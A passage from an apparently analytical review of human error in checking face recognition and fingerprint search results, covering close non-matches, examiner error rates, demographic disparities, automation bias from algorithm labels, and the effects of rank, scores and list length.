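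The result changes if the agency tightens the threshold as its gallery grows. A search for someone who is not in a gallery of 10,000, with a false match rate of one in 1,000, returns ten false matches on average. So does a search in a gallery of a million with a rate of one in 100,000. If reviewers judge each match separately and accept them at the rates above, the small gallery produces 0.85 false identifications per search and the large one 2.1. The stricter threshold keeps the reviewer's workload constant, but the larger gallery still produces about two and a half times as many false identifications. An investigative search without a threshold lacks even the protection that a stricter threshold provides.

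### Fingerprints that nearly match

Fingerprint examiners face the same selection effect, though they have more training and usually more time. Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues expect examiners to encounter close non-matches more often as AFIS galleries grow (*Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, 2022).

Duke Law's *fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020) reports a study in which Jay Koehler and Shiquan Liu measured how often close non-matches mislead professionals. A compulsory proficiency test for 125 fingerprint agencies included two such pairs. On one, 17 of 107 agencies made a false identification (15.9%, 95% confidence interval 9.5% to 24.2%). On the other, 27 of 96 did (28.1%, 95% confidence interval 19.4% to 38.2%). These rates leave out some of the 125 agencies. With all 125 counted, the rates are 14% and 22%.

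According to Eldridge and colleagues, the agencies were Chinese, and the first pair had been used before. In an earlier American-funded study, 11 of 124 examiners (about 9%) wrongly identified the same pair, as did 3 of 29 experienced examiners (about 10%) in another earlier test. The rate in the proficiency test was 16%. The difference may come from the examiners, the test conditions or the way the researchers counted answers, but the pair misled a noticeable share of professionals each time. Some close non-matches are less deceptive. A 2012 experiment used five from a search of about 600 million fingerprint images, and its 158 experts had a false identification rate of 2.2%.

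Studies sponsored by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) have found much lower rates. In the first, Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each (*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, 2011). The pairs from different people came from difficult results of searches in the FBI's database, which then held the prints of 58 million people. Examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons (0.15%). They missed matches far more often, wrongly excluding the true source in 7.5% of comparisons.

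The most recent study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), tested 156 examiners on pairs from searches of the FBI's newer and larger system, Next Generation Identification. Each examiner received 80 different-person pairs and 20 same-person pairs. Examiners did not know these proportions and could not skip a comparison (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*). The examiners made false identifications in 0.2% of their 11,394 responses to different-person pairs, and one participant made more than half of these errors.

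The error rates from the proficiency test are roughly a hundred times higher than those from the FBI-sponsored studies. Much of this difference probably comes from how the pairs were chosen. At least one of the two pairs in the proficiency test had already misled examiners, so the test's error rate reflects performance on an exceptionally close non-match. The FBI-sponsored studies averaged over many search results, which can hide a few dangerous pairs. If one different-person pair in a hundred misled 20% of examiners and the other 99 misled nobody, the overall rate would be 0.2%.

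In the study by Hicklin and colleagues, however, no two examiners made the same false identification. Each of the study's 151 different-person pairs received about 75 responses on average, so a pair that misled 16% of examiners should have produced about a dozen errors. None of the 151 pairs can have been nearly as deceptive as the two in the proficiency test. Exceptionally deceptive pairs may still occur in searches, since finding none among 151 is statistically compatible with a true share of up to about 2%.

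Eldridge and colleagues also found that very close non-matches are uncommon even when experts look for them. They built a library of fingermarks from about 100 donors and asked police laboratories to search large databases for each mark. From a random list of 467 cases, the researchers agreed on 35 as good close non-matches. They tested 18 of these, each on 40 to 47 examiners, who made very few false identifications. The examiners knew that the study was about close non-matches, so they may have been unusually careful. But they could not answer "inconclusive", which should have increased errors.

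That experiment also found no reliable warning sign. Ten experts had predicted which parts of a finger or palm would yield close non-matches, such as areas where many ridges end in the same direction. But marks from those areas produced slightly fewer false identifications than ordinary marks. The examiners also didn't agree on which pairs were close.

### Whether larger databases have raised false identifications

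The FBI-sponsored studies offer the best comparison over time. The later study was partly meant to find out whether examiners' performance had changed since the first, according to its invitation, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023). Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had increased the rate of false identifications.

The raw rate is slightly higher in the later study, at 0.2% against 0.15%. Excluding prints that examiners judged too poor to use would put the later figure between 0.2% and 0.3%. But one examiner made most of the errors, and the rate among the other 155 was about 0.1% or less. Both studies recorded so few errors that a moderate increase or decrease would be hard to detect.

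The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the database, because the examiners and the prints were different. Laboratories had also become more aware of close non-matches in the meantime, partly because of the false identification of Brandon Mayfield in 2004. Hicklin and colleagues suggest that precautions against the risks of large searches may be working where laboratories have adopted them. If so, the database could have made comparisons harder while better practice kept the error rate down. Researchers could test this directly by searching for the same marks in a small and a large database, then giving examiners the top wrong candidate from each.

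Evidence from casework is even weaker. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* mentions a fingerprint service with operational error rates similar to those in the 2011 study, but nobody knows the true source of each print in casework, so a service can count only the errors that somebody discovers.

The errors in the FBI-sponsored studies also differ in kind from those in the face experiments. Five of the six false identifications in the 2011 study involved pairs that a large majority of the other examiners correctly excluded. Four of the five marks behind these errors came from galvanised metal, which supplied only 18% of the marks in different-person pairs. The images often showed light ridges instead of the dark ones examiners expect. The errors seem to have come more from individual examiners misreading difficult marks than from resemblances that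 would fool anyone.

Some of the missed matches were difficult for more than one examiner. If errors were independent, two examiners would both exclude the true source in about 0.56% of comparisons, the square of one examiner's 7.5% rate. Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85%. In the later study, different examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions. A second examiner would therefore have caught the false identifications in both studies, but not all of the missed matches.

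The reliability of an identification also depends on the base rate. Ulery and colleagues point out that the true source is present much more often when detectives already have a suspect than when an AFIS supplies the candidates. In the 2011 study, more than half of the pairs came from the same person, and 0.2% of the identifications were wrong. In the later study, only a fifth of the pairs came from the same person, and a little over 1% of the identifications were wrong. The lower base rate accounts for most of the increase.

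### Faces of other races

Algorithms make false matches much more often in some demographic groups than in others, as the NIST results for West African women and Eastern European men show. Several earlier studies found that human viewers are also worse at matching some faces, namely those of an ethnicity other than their own. If examiners struggle with the same faces as the algorithm, they are most likely to miss its mistakes in the groups where it makes the most.

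Compounding is only the disparity between groups that reviewers add to the algorithm's own. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 false matches in group A for every 10 in group B. If reviewers accept 20% of the false matches in both groups, they make 20 false identifications in group A and two in group B. The disparity is still tenfold, and it comes entirely from the algorithm. If reviewers instead accept 30% in group A because they find those faces harder to tell apart, they make 30 false identifications there, and compounding raises the disparity from tenfold to fifteenfold.

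Researchers have measured the algorithms' racial disparities and, in separate experiments, people's difficulty identifying faces of other races. The idea that these errors compound is an inference from the two findings. Measuring the compounding would require showing false matches from each racial group to reviewers from each group. Edakoth and colleagues had a suitable pool of volunteers, with 349 Black and 250 White participants, but report only their combined results. Merino and colleagues used equal numbers of Black and White faces and also report only combined results.

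Merino and colleagues describe an earlier test that varied the race of both the viewer and the face. It used 20 pairs of faces, half Black and half White, chosen with an algorithm to be difficult. About half of the 105 untrained participants were Black and half were White. Both groups did badly, with median accuracy ranging from 56% to 64%, so the race of the viewer and the face together can account for a difference of at most eight percentage points. But half of the pairs showed the same person, so these figures combine false identifications with missed matches.

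The passport experiment produced the opposite of the usual pattern. Participants answered correctly for 52.3% of non-Caucasian applicants and 48.1% of Caucasian ones, and they chose fewer wrong faces on the non-Caucasian lists. White and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the published result does not separate participants by ethnicity. They suggest that the gallery may explain the difference. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had far more Caucasian faces to choose from and could find closer look-alikes. By the same reasoning, a police gallery that over-represents a minority would produce closer look-alikes for members of that minority, whatever the reviewers' ethnicity.

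A high false match rate could also make some errors easier to catch. An algorithm that distinguishes one group's faces poorly may give high scores to pairs that look plainly different to someone familiar with those faces. A reviewer from that group might reject most of these pairs, while a reviewer who has the same difficulty as the algorithm would not. How much errors compound may therefore depend on who reviews the matches as well as on which algorithm the agency buys.

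## How an algorithm's verdict changes a reviewer's judgement

The reviewers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 21% of the hardest false matches without knowing any algorithm's verdict on them. In practice, reviewers usually know the verdict. For example, the operator of an electronic passport gate watches a screen that shows how well each traveller matches the passport photograph and flags possible mismatches. Part of the operator's job is to overrule the gate when it wrongly accepts or rejects someone, which requires a judgement independent of the information on the screen.

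Psychologists test whether people can judge in this way by showing them pairs of faces labelled "same" or "different". A given pair has the correct label for some participants and the wrong one for others.

### Labels that people try to ignore

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, modelled their task on a passport gate. Thirty students compared 210 pairs of photographs, each with a controlled portrait and an ordinary student ID picture. Only 15 pairs showed different people, because impostors are uncommon at borders. Each pair had a label, which was correct for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the other 20%. The researchers warned the students that some labels were wrong and told them to ignore all of them.

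| Label | Correct answers on same-person pairs | Correct answers on different-person pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81% | 69% |
| Unresolved | 76% | 63% |
| Wrong | 72% | 61% |

The students failed to ignore the labels, but a wrong "same" label did little damage. They made false identifications on 39% of the different-person pairs with that label, only slightly more than the 37% on pairs marked "unresolved", which gave no verdict. The rate was 31% when the pairs were correctly labelled "different". The only statistically significant difference was between correct and wrong labels, with same-person and different-person pairs combined. Each student saw only three different-person pairs with a wrong label, so the estimate of the harm is rough.

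In two further experiments, Fysh and Bindemann changed the instructions, for instance by asking people to check whether each label was right, but accuracy was again lower when the labels were wrong. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) report that participants who had just completed a round with only correct labels, and had received feedback on their answers, depended on the labels more and made more errors when wrong ones appeared.

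### Attention or readiness to agree

Fysh and Bindemann thought a label might draw attention away from the faces, which would lower d′ rather than only shift c. Howard and colleagues tested this with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland, 33 of whom they excluded for misjudging pairs of celebrities.

Each volunteer judged twelve difficult pairs on paper, half of them showing the same person. A control group saw no labels. Everyone else received one of two versions of the questionnaire, and a pair labelled "same person" on a green background in one version was labelled "different people" on an orange background in the other. The labels were therefore right exactly half the time and gave no information about the correct answer.

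| Label | "Same" on same-person pairs | "Same" on different-person pairs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The criterion differed by 0.22 between the two labels, with the control group about midway between them. The confidence intervals for d′ overlapped, and the area under the curve differed by less than 0.02 across the conditions. The volunteers evidently still looked at the faces and could tell them apart about equally well in every condition, but they needed less resemblance to answer "same" when the label was "same". Sensitivity may have fallen slightly, since d′ was 0.15 lower after a "same" label and overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference of that size.

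Howard and colleagues describe the label's effect as a full point on the seven-point scale. That is true near the middle of the scale, where a label could change an answer from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched. Averaged over all answers, ratings of the same pair differed by only 0.39 of a point between the two labels. Even so, a wrong "same" label raised false identifications by about a third, from 19% to 25%.

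### Whether it matters who gave the answer

Howard and colleagues tested whether automation bias is specific to advice from a machine. They told one group of volunteers that a computer had labelled the pairs and another group that a person had, but the labels were otherwise identical. The labels had a similar effect on both groups. Volunteers judged more different-person pairs to be the same person when the label was "same" than when it was "different", by 8.7 percentage points in the computer group and 8.3 points in the person group. For same-person pairs, the differences were 5.8 and 5.2 points.

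Labels attributed to a person influenced the volunteers' answers as much as labels attributed to a computer, even though more volunteers distrusted the human source. Before the task, 18% of the human-label group said they did not trust a human to identify a person, while 8% of the computer-label group said they did not trust a computer to do so.

These nearly identical figures give no sign that a computer is more persuasive than a person, but the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for either. The two groups contained 120 and 103 people, and the published test statistics imply a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points on the difference between them, which is as large as the effect itself. The volunteers also learned nothing about how accurate their source was. A border officer who has read that the gate outperforms people may well treat its verdict differently from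 a colleague's.

Other research suggests that a prior answer affects people whether or not it comes from an algorithm. Fysh and Bindemann cite an experiment in which people matched faces less accurately after researchers led them to believe that two different people were the same person. They also cite their own earlier work showing that people identify a face more slowly and less accurately when words beside it contradict its identity. The simplest account is that any earlier answer shifts a reviewer's criterion, and that beliefs about the source's accuracy can make the shift larger or smaller. If that is right, showing reviewers a colleague's verdict instead of the algorithm's would make their judgements little more independent.

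### Harder faces and stated accuracy

Reviewers should rely more on a good aid when the faces give them less information. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) tested this by drawing a surgical-style mask on one face in each pair. The 150 people in the first study did the same task as Howard's volunteers, again with labels that were right half the time. The 497 people in the second study included two groups who saw masked faces and read a fictitious accuracy figure for the algorithm, either 65% or 95%.

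| Faces and stated accuracy | "Same" on different-person pairs after a "same" label | "Same" on different-person pairs after a "different" label | Shift in c between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, none stated | 21% | 16% | 0.21 |
| Mask, none stated | 33% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Mask, 65% stated | 29% | 24% | 0.16 |
| Mask, 95% stated | 32% | 21% | 0.25 |

Masks doubled the influence of the labels. They also made people less accurate, but no less certain. The average strength of certainty was 1.88 out of 3 both with and without masks. Reviewers in this position would not be able to tell from how sure they felt that they were relying more on the algorithm.

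Barragan and colleagues conclude that telling reviewers the algorithm's error rate can reduce its influence. The shift in c was smaller in the second study, though only the 65% group differed significantly from the first study's masked group. But the table shows that reviewers did not become much better at catching the algorithm's false matches. After a wrong "same" label, they still made false identifications on 29% or 32% of different-person pairs, compared with 33% when they had no accuracy figure. The larger change was that they overruled correct "different" labels more often.

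The comparison also spans two studies, because every masked group in the second saw an accuracy figure. Kokje and colleagues compared different stated accuracies within one experiment. Their 94 participants, nearly all in Germany, judged 192 pairs of faces in four blocks. One block had no verdicts, and the other three had verdicts from a real algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. The screen showed the algorithm's accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown, and the researchers rotated the pairs among these conditions.

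Stated accuracy made no significant difference to overall performance, but people caught fewer of the algorithm's mistakes when told it was highly accurate. The published statistical model implies that a typical participant judged a typical mislabelled pair correctly 73% of the time when told the algorithm was 95% accurate, 79% when told it was 70% accurate, and 80% when given no figure. On correctly labelled pairs, the three rates were all about 95%, so the claim of high accuracy brought no measurable benefit.

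This conflicts with the hope that an accuracy figure makes reviewers more careful. The experiment by Kokje and colleagues is better evidence here because the same people saw the same algorithm under each description. But each block contained only three or four mistakes, including both missed and false matches. Reviewers also can't tell from an overall accuracy rate how often the system is right in the kind of case they are reviewing.

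### Why aided people do worse than the algorithm alone

The experiments with random labels can show influence, but not whether a person and a good algorithm work well together. Carragher and Hancock (2022) examined this in five experiments with 608 people in the United Kingdom, reported in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Everyone first compared 84 pairs of faces without help. The aided groups then compared another 84 with the computer's answer shown on the screen, and the researchers asked them to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

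The researchers added mistakes to the results of a real algorithm, which had got every pair right. In most of the experiments, they added the mistakes to the pairs with scores closest to the algorithm's threshold, where a real error would be most likely.

| The aid | Accuracy of the aid alone | Accuracy of people alone | Accuracy of people with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
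| Verdict with similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Less accurate, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Less accurate, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

In every row, the aid improved people's accuracy, but they would have done better by copying it. With the most accurate aid and no similarity score, participants overruled an average of between 12 and 14 of its 82 correct verdicts, even though they knew how accurate it was. Adding the similarity score made no significant difference. Kokje and colleagues report that a study by Mueller and colleagues also found no gain in accuracy from scores, although plain verdicts biased the answers more.

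The gain from the aid and the harm from a wrong label probably have the same cause. If the labels are always right, every shift in the criterion pushes an answer the right way. A person's measured sensitivity then becomes

d′ with the aid = d′ without it + (c after "different" − c after "same")

even though the person sees the faces no better than before. With the 97.6% accurate aid, d′ rose from 1.67 to 2.34, which corresponds to a shift in c of about 0.7. That is three times the shift in Howard's experiment, as one would expect with a much better aid. The formula for an ideal monitor, introduced earlier, calls for a shift of about 4.4 at this accuracy, if the aid's mistakes are no harder than other pairs. The participants thus moved only about a sixth of the way. Carragher and Hancock found no effect of the aid on c itself, but they calculated it over both labels together, so shifts in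 opposite directions would have cancelled out.

When the aid was wrong, the same shift made participants less accurate. Accuracy on different-person pairs with a wrong "same" label fell by about 15 percentage points from the unaided phase, compared with about 3 in the control group, though this estimate rests on only two pairs of faces. A correct "different" label improved accuracy by about 6 points relative to the control group. Since 41 of the 42 labels on different-person pairs were correct, the aid prevented about twenty false identifications for every one it caused.

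That favourable balance depends on the reviewer seeing both kinds of verdict. The benefit in the experiment came from the many correct "different" verdicts. In a gallery search with a threshold, the reviewer never sees these, and the displayed verdict can only push the reviewer towards "same". The finding that people do worse than the algorithm alone also does not apply directly to police searches. Some of the participants' errors came from changing a correct "different" to "same", which a reviewer who sees only reported matches cannot do. Review in these searches can therefore remove false identifications but not add any, though it can also discard correct matches. At a border gate, where staff also deal with travellers whom the system has rejected, staff can make both mistakes.

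Carragher and Hancock found that people using an aid did worse than the aid alone, even when its mistakes should have been obvious. For one group, they put the aid's errors on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. They expected this group to do best, because participants could beat the aid by correcting those errors and accepting every other label. The group's d′ was 2.27, against 2.62 for the aid alone, and its accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the label was wrong. Accuracy fell more in the group whose aid made its errors on hard pairs. Correct labels also helped most on the hardest pairs.

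People follow the label more when they are unsure about the faces, as they do when the faces are masked. They still don't follow it enough to get the full benefit of a good aid, as Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues also found in 2025.

Two other groups received an aid that was right only 55% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed from the unaided phase. Some of these participants had been told only that the aid was right on "most" trials, so they could have assumed it was a good one. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people may be able to gauge an aid's accuracy as they use it. The unchanged scores show that participants were not simply copying the aid, but not that anyone had recognised it as poor, because labels that are right about half the time help on about as many pairs as they hurt. Howard's random labels likewise left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 73% to 74% compared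 with 75% without labels, even though they shifted the answers to individual pairs.

### Trust and overruling

If people lose accuracy by overruling a good system, those who trust it more should do better. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found that they did in a study of 160 people in the United States. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with an aid that was right on 38 of them. They knew the aid was 95% accurate and had seen three example verdicts, including a mistake.

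Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%. The 130 participants who said beforehand that they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points, and the 30 who did not by 6.25. The more participants' trust in the system exceeded their confidence in themselves, the more they tended to improve (a correlation of 0.32). Participants' confidence in their own ability was not significantly related to their actual accuracy, so it was a poor basis for overruling the system.

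But participants who trusted the system were worse at catching its mistakes. On the pairs the system got wrong, both groups were about 78% accurate without labels. When they saw the system's wrong verdict, accuracy fell to 67% among those who distrusted the system and to 53% among those who trusted it. The difference between the groups was only just significant, and the researchers had not planned this comparison. They also could not assign people to trust or distrust the system, so something else about the two groups may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is in the expected direction, since trust raises accuracy on the 38 pairs the system gets right and lowers it on the two it gets wrong. An average score mostly reflects the 38.

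Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a human safeguard. A reviewer who approved every verdict would have scored 95%, better than the average participant, but would have caught none of the algorithm's errors. Carragher and colleagues also argue that a team should be judged by whether it is more accurate than either member alone, not by how much the person improves.

Their results also suggest a more useful way to treat disagreements, which is to send this small set of cases to a more careful examination. On average, participants corrected 1.1 of the system's two mistakes and overruled 2.6 of its 38 correct verdicts, so they were right in about 30% of their disagreements with it. That is too low for the reviewer's answer to settle the matter automatically, but it means the system was wrong six times as often in these cases as it was overall (5%).

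Seventy-four participants did much better than average, matching or exceeding the system's 95% accuracy, and fifteen of them made no errors. They tended to be good at matching faces without help and to trust the system. Carragher and colleagues suggest that agencies could look for such people when recruiting, but a test of 40 pairs is too short to identify them reliably. Three other participants had perfect scores without the aid, and all three made mistakes once they had it.

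### From volunteers to professional reviewers

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or a member of the public taking part for course credit or a small payment. Wrong answers had no serious consequences, such as a missed flight or a jail sentence. Professionals may take more care, but they are not necessarily better at the task. *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) cites research in which notaries and supermarket cashiers, like passport officers, matched faces no better than average. Daily work with an accurate system may also strengthen trust in it. In the 2024 experiment, trust rose slightly after only 40 pairs, and 14 of the 30 people who had distrusted the system said afterwards that it had helped them.

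The simulated systems also made far more mistakes than real ones. Their error rates ranged from 2.4% to 50%, while Carragher and Hancock cite a European requirement that border gates accept no more than one impostor in a thousand. Frequent mistakes give participants reason to stay alert, so these experiments may understate how strongly a nearly perfect system sways people. Participants could also generally take as long as they wanted, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* indicates that people rely more on automation when they are rushed.

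The faces differ from operational cases too. Barragan and colleagues note that modern commercial algorithms made no errors on any of their pairs. The false matches in these studies were therefore mostly wrong labels on pairs a good algorithm would have told apart, whereas an agency reviewer sees the label with a look-alike. A rough projection of the combined effect of label and resemblance starts from the d′ of 1.24 and c of 0.18 behind the 21% acceptance rate in the study by Edakoth and colleagues. It assumes that a "same" verdict lowers c by half the total shift between labels, as it did for Howard's volunteers. The acceptance rate then rises to about 25% with the shift Howard and colleagues measured, and to about 32% with the larger shift implied by Carragher and Hancock's results. Resemblance would still account for most of the accepted false matches, but the displayed verdict would increase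 their number by between a sixth and a half.

None of these experiments tested trained forensic facial examiners. Carragher and colleagues consider it a priority to study professionals who work with such systems. Howard and colleagues think examiners who understand how an algorithm works might learn to give its verdict the right weight, or might reach their own answer before seeing the algorithm's. They also cite evidence that super-recognisers are more reluctant than other people to answer "same" on difficult pairs, which would give some protection against false matches.

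Skill alone is unlikely to remove the influence of an algorithm's verdict. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, people's unaided ability had no significant relation to how much they gained from the aid. If a "same" verdict lowered an examiner's c by 0.11, as much as it lowers a volunteer's, an examiner with a d′ of 3 and a c of 0.16 would accept 6.1% of different-person pairs instead of 4.8%. For a volunteer with a d′ of 1.39, the same shift would raise acceptance from about 20% to 23%. The examiner would still make far fewer false identifications, but the verdict would increase them by about a quarter, proportionally more than it would for the volunteer. Whether an examiner's criterion moves that far depends on training and working methods, since an examiner who must document each feature before reaching a conclusion has more evidence to weigh against the verdict than a volunteer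 who glances at two photographs.

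## How ranked lists and scores affect examiners

A label in a face-matching experiment gives one verdict on one pair, whereas a ranked list with scores shows examiners which candidate the algorithm placed first, and by how much, before they look closely.

### What rank, score and list length convey

Rank is useful because true matches usually come first. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, write that most matches found through an AFIS are the top candidate. For faces, NIST reported in 2019 that the best algorithms ranked the right person first in about 99.9% of searches, given good portraits and a gallery of 12 million that included the person.

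Rank only compares the candidates with one another, so every list has a first candidate, even when the person being searched for is not in the gallery. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 searches, 300 of them for people in its gallery, and the algorithm puts 270 of those people first and 10 second. The first candidate is then the right person in 27% of all searches and someone else in 73%. The second candidate is the right person in 1%.

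An ideal examiner would take these odds into account. If the examiner has a d′ of 2 for every comparison and both kinds of error are equally serious, the formula for an ideal monitor gives a criterion of 0.50 for the first candidate and 2.30 for the second. The examiner would then recognise 69% of the true matches in first place but only about 10% of those in second. This produces the most correct answers overall, but it misses most of the few true matches further down the list.

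The top rank can also mislead examiners. The first candidate is the most likely to be a true match, but if the list has no true match, it is the closest look-alike and so the easiest to mistake for one. The algorithm derives rank from the same ridges or facial features that the examiner compares, so rank is not independent evidence.

Scores also show how far apart the candidates are. The top three scores in Grother's example list are 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626, so the first two candidates are almost tied and the third is far behind. The ranks alone would not show this. A high top score with a wide gap below it is better evidence of a match than a low score barely ahead of the next, provided the examiner knows what scores the algorithm usually gives to strangers.

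The length of a list is informative only if the system uses a threshold, as many do, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). In those systems, a list of one means that no other gallery entry reached the threshold.

### Moving the true match in fingerprint lists

In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested the effect of rank by adding altered AFIS lists to the normal casework of 23 qualified fingerprint examiners, who did not know they were in a study. Each examiner received one list for each of the same 160 marks, all of medium or low quality. Half of the lists had 10 candidates and half had 20, which made 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. The examiners had to compare every candidate, even after finding a match, and answer "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive".

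The other candidates came from a search of only about 3,000 sets of prints. About half of the lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed first, near the top, near the bottom or last. The same match appeared in different positions for different examiners, so the prints could not explain differences in examiners' results between positions.

The examiners missed 502 of the 1,832 true matches (27.4%), either by excluding them or by calling them inconclusive. Dror and Wertheim give the rate for each position in their project report:

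| Place of the true match in a list of 10 | Place in a list of 20 | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1st | 26.2% |
| 2nd | 3rd | 28.3% |
| 8th | 15th | 31.3% |
| 10th | 20th | 26.3% |

These differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.34), and examiners missed the match about as often in first place as in last.

Examiners spent significantly longer on the true match when it came first on the list than when the same print came lower down. They also spent less time per comparison on the longer lists, but did not miss more matches there.

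Examiners missed more matches when they compared prints quickly, especially when the match was listed below first place. If the researchers' statistical model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, halving the comparison time was associated with about 50% higher odds of missing a match below first place and about 25% higher odds of missing one in first place. The model predicts somewhat more misses in first place for long comparisons, which explains how position could matter for quick comparisons but make no difference overall. Dror and colleagues state in their abstract that position affected missed matches, but the project report supports an effect of position only in combination with comparison time.

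The examiners chose how long to look, so the link between speed and errors is only a correlation. An examiner who wrongly decides early that two prints differ has no reason to keep comparing them.

The examiners also made 49 false identifications, about one for every 75 lists. These clustered in the first two places. Each step down a 10-candidate list reduced the odds of a false identification by about 35%, and each step down a 20-candidate list by about 42%. In 37 of the 49 cases, the examiner identified more than one candidate on the same list, which cannot be right. Dror and Wertheim think the examiner probably clicked the wrong button in these cases. The remaining 12 errors also clustered near the top.

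This does not prove that rank caused the errors, because strangers near the top of a list also usually resembled the mark more than those near the bottom. The researchers had moved only the true match and left the strangers in the algorithm's order. Dror and Wertheim argue that if resemblance alone were responsible, false identifications would occur only on lists without the true match, yet some occurred on lists where the match was lower down. But the examiners failed to recognise more than a quarter of the true matches, so they could have missed the match and then accepted the closest stranger. The evidence from these lists is also weak, because all four of the errors on 20-candidate lists that contained the match were among the probable clicking mistakes.

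### Changing the scores

Dror and Wertheim report two more experiments of about the same size. In Experiment 2, they widened the range of scores on some lists by raising the highest scores and lowering the lowest. On some lists they also shuffled the images, so rank and score no longer reflected resemblance.

Examiners missed 24.8% of the true matches, and stretching the scores made no significant difference. They missed more matches on the shuffled lists, but those matches had lower scores (an average of 1,539, compared with 2,936 on unshuffled lists) and would usually have had lower ranks too. It is therefore unclear whether rank or score was responsible.

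The shuffled lists are a better test of whether rank itself attracts false identifications, because their first candidate was no more likely than any other to resemble the mark. The 31 false identifications in Experiment 2 again clustered near the top, and on 10-candidate lists they were more common after shuffling. This suggests that rank has some effect of its own. But the researchers analysed the shuffled and unshuffled lists together, and 31 errors are too few for a firm conclusion.

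Experiment 3 varied both the position of the true match and the scores. Examiners missed 15.6% of the matches, and neither change made an overall difference to that rate. They no longer spent significantly longer on a match in first place, but they spent longer on candidates with higher scores. The pattern for quick comparisons did not recur either, and in this experiment's model, a position below first was more harmful in slow comparisons than in quick ones.

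In Dror and Wertheim's three experiments, examiners seem to use rank or score to decide where to spend their time, but the effect on their final answers is inconsistent. The experiments therefore support a more limited conclusion than Dror and Wertheim's own, which is that rank affected the examiners but scores did not, or not as strongly.

Researchers also disagree about whether people should see scores. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* reports that a Dutch police service is considering hiding the scores and shuffling the list, but calls for more research first. For one-to-one face checks, *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* recommends always showing the score. Participants who saw only a "match" or "mismatch" verdict were overconfident about pairs near the algorithm's threshold, while those who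 saw the score used it. The experiment compared a score with a verdict, so it does not show that a score is better than no information.

### Longer lists of faces

*Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) tested how list length affects inexperienced and experienced face reviewers. In one experiment, Australian government employees who compared faces for a living reviewed lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026). In both groups, lists of 100 led to more false identifications and fewer correct ones. Reviewers also took longer and were less confident.

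Longer lists should lead to more false identifications, because every extra stranger is another opportunity for a mistake. If a reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each stranger, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is about 10% for a list of 10 strangers, 40% for 50 and 63% for 100. The real increase should be smaller, since strangers far down the list resemble the probe less. A longer list can also reduce correct identifications, for instance if a reviewer settles on a stranger before reaching the true match.

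In the face task, accurate answers tended to come quickly. Heyer and colleagues infer that reviewers either find the match early or search without success and then guess. A slow response may only mean that the reviewer searched the list and found no convincing match, so rushing reviewers would not necessarily make them more accurate. In Dror's first experiment, fingerprint examiners made more mistakes on quick comparisons, but they had to judge every candidate separately.

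The fingerprint experiments found no effect of list length on missed matches, but they compared only lists of 10 and 20 candidates. The list in the Robert Williams case had 243 candidates, more than twice as many as the longest list Heyer and colleagues tested.

A longer list is worthwhile only if it includes true matches that a shorter one would leave out. With good portraits and a leading algorithm, it adds very few. A poor surveillance image may push the true match far down the ranking, so an agency has a reason to request more candidates. But the poor image also makes it harder for the reviewer to reject all the wrong candidates that a longer list adds.

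### Scores and criminal records beside faces

Many face recognition systems display biographical details as well as scores, whereas the Dutch fingerprint service's list shows only the print, a file number and a score. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested how biographical details and scores affect judgements of faces.

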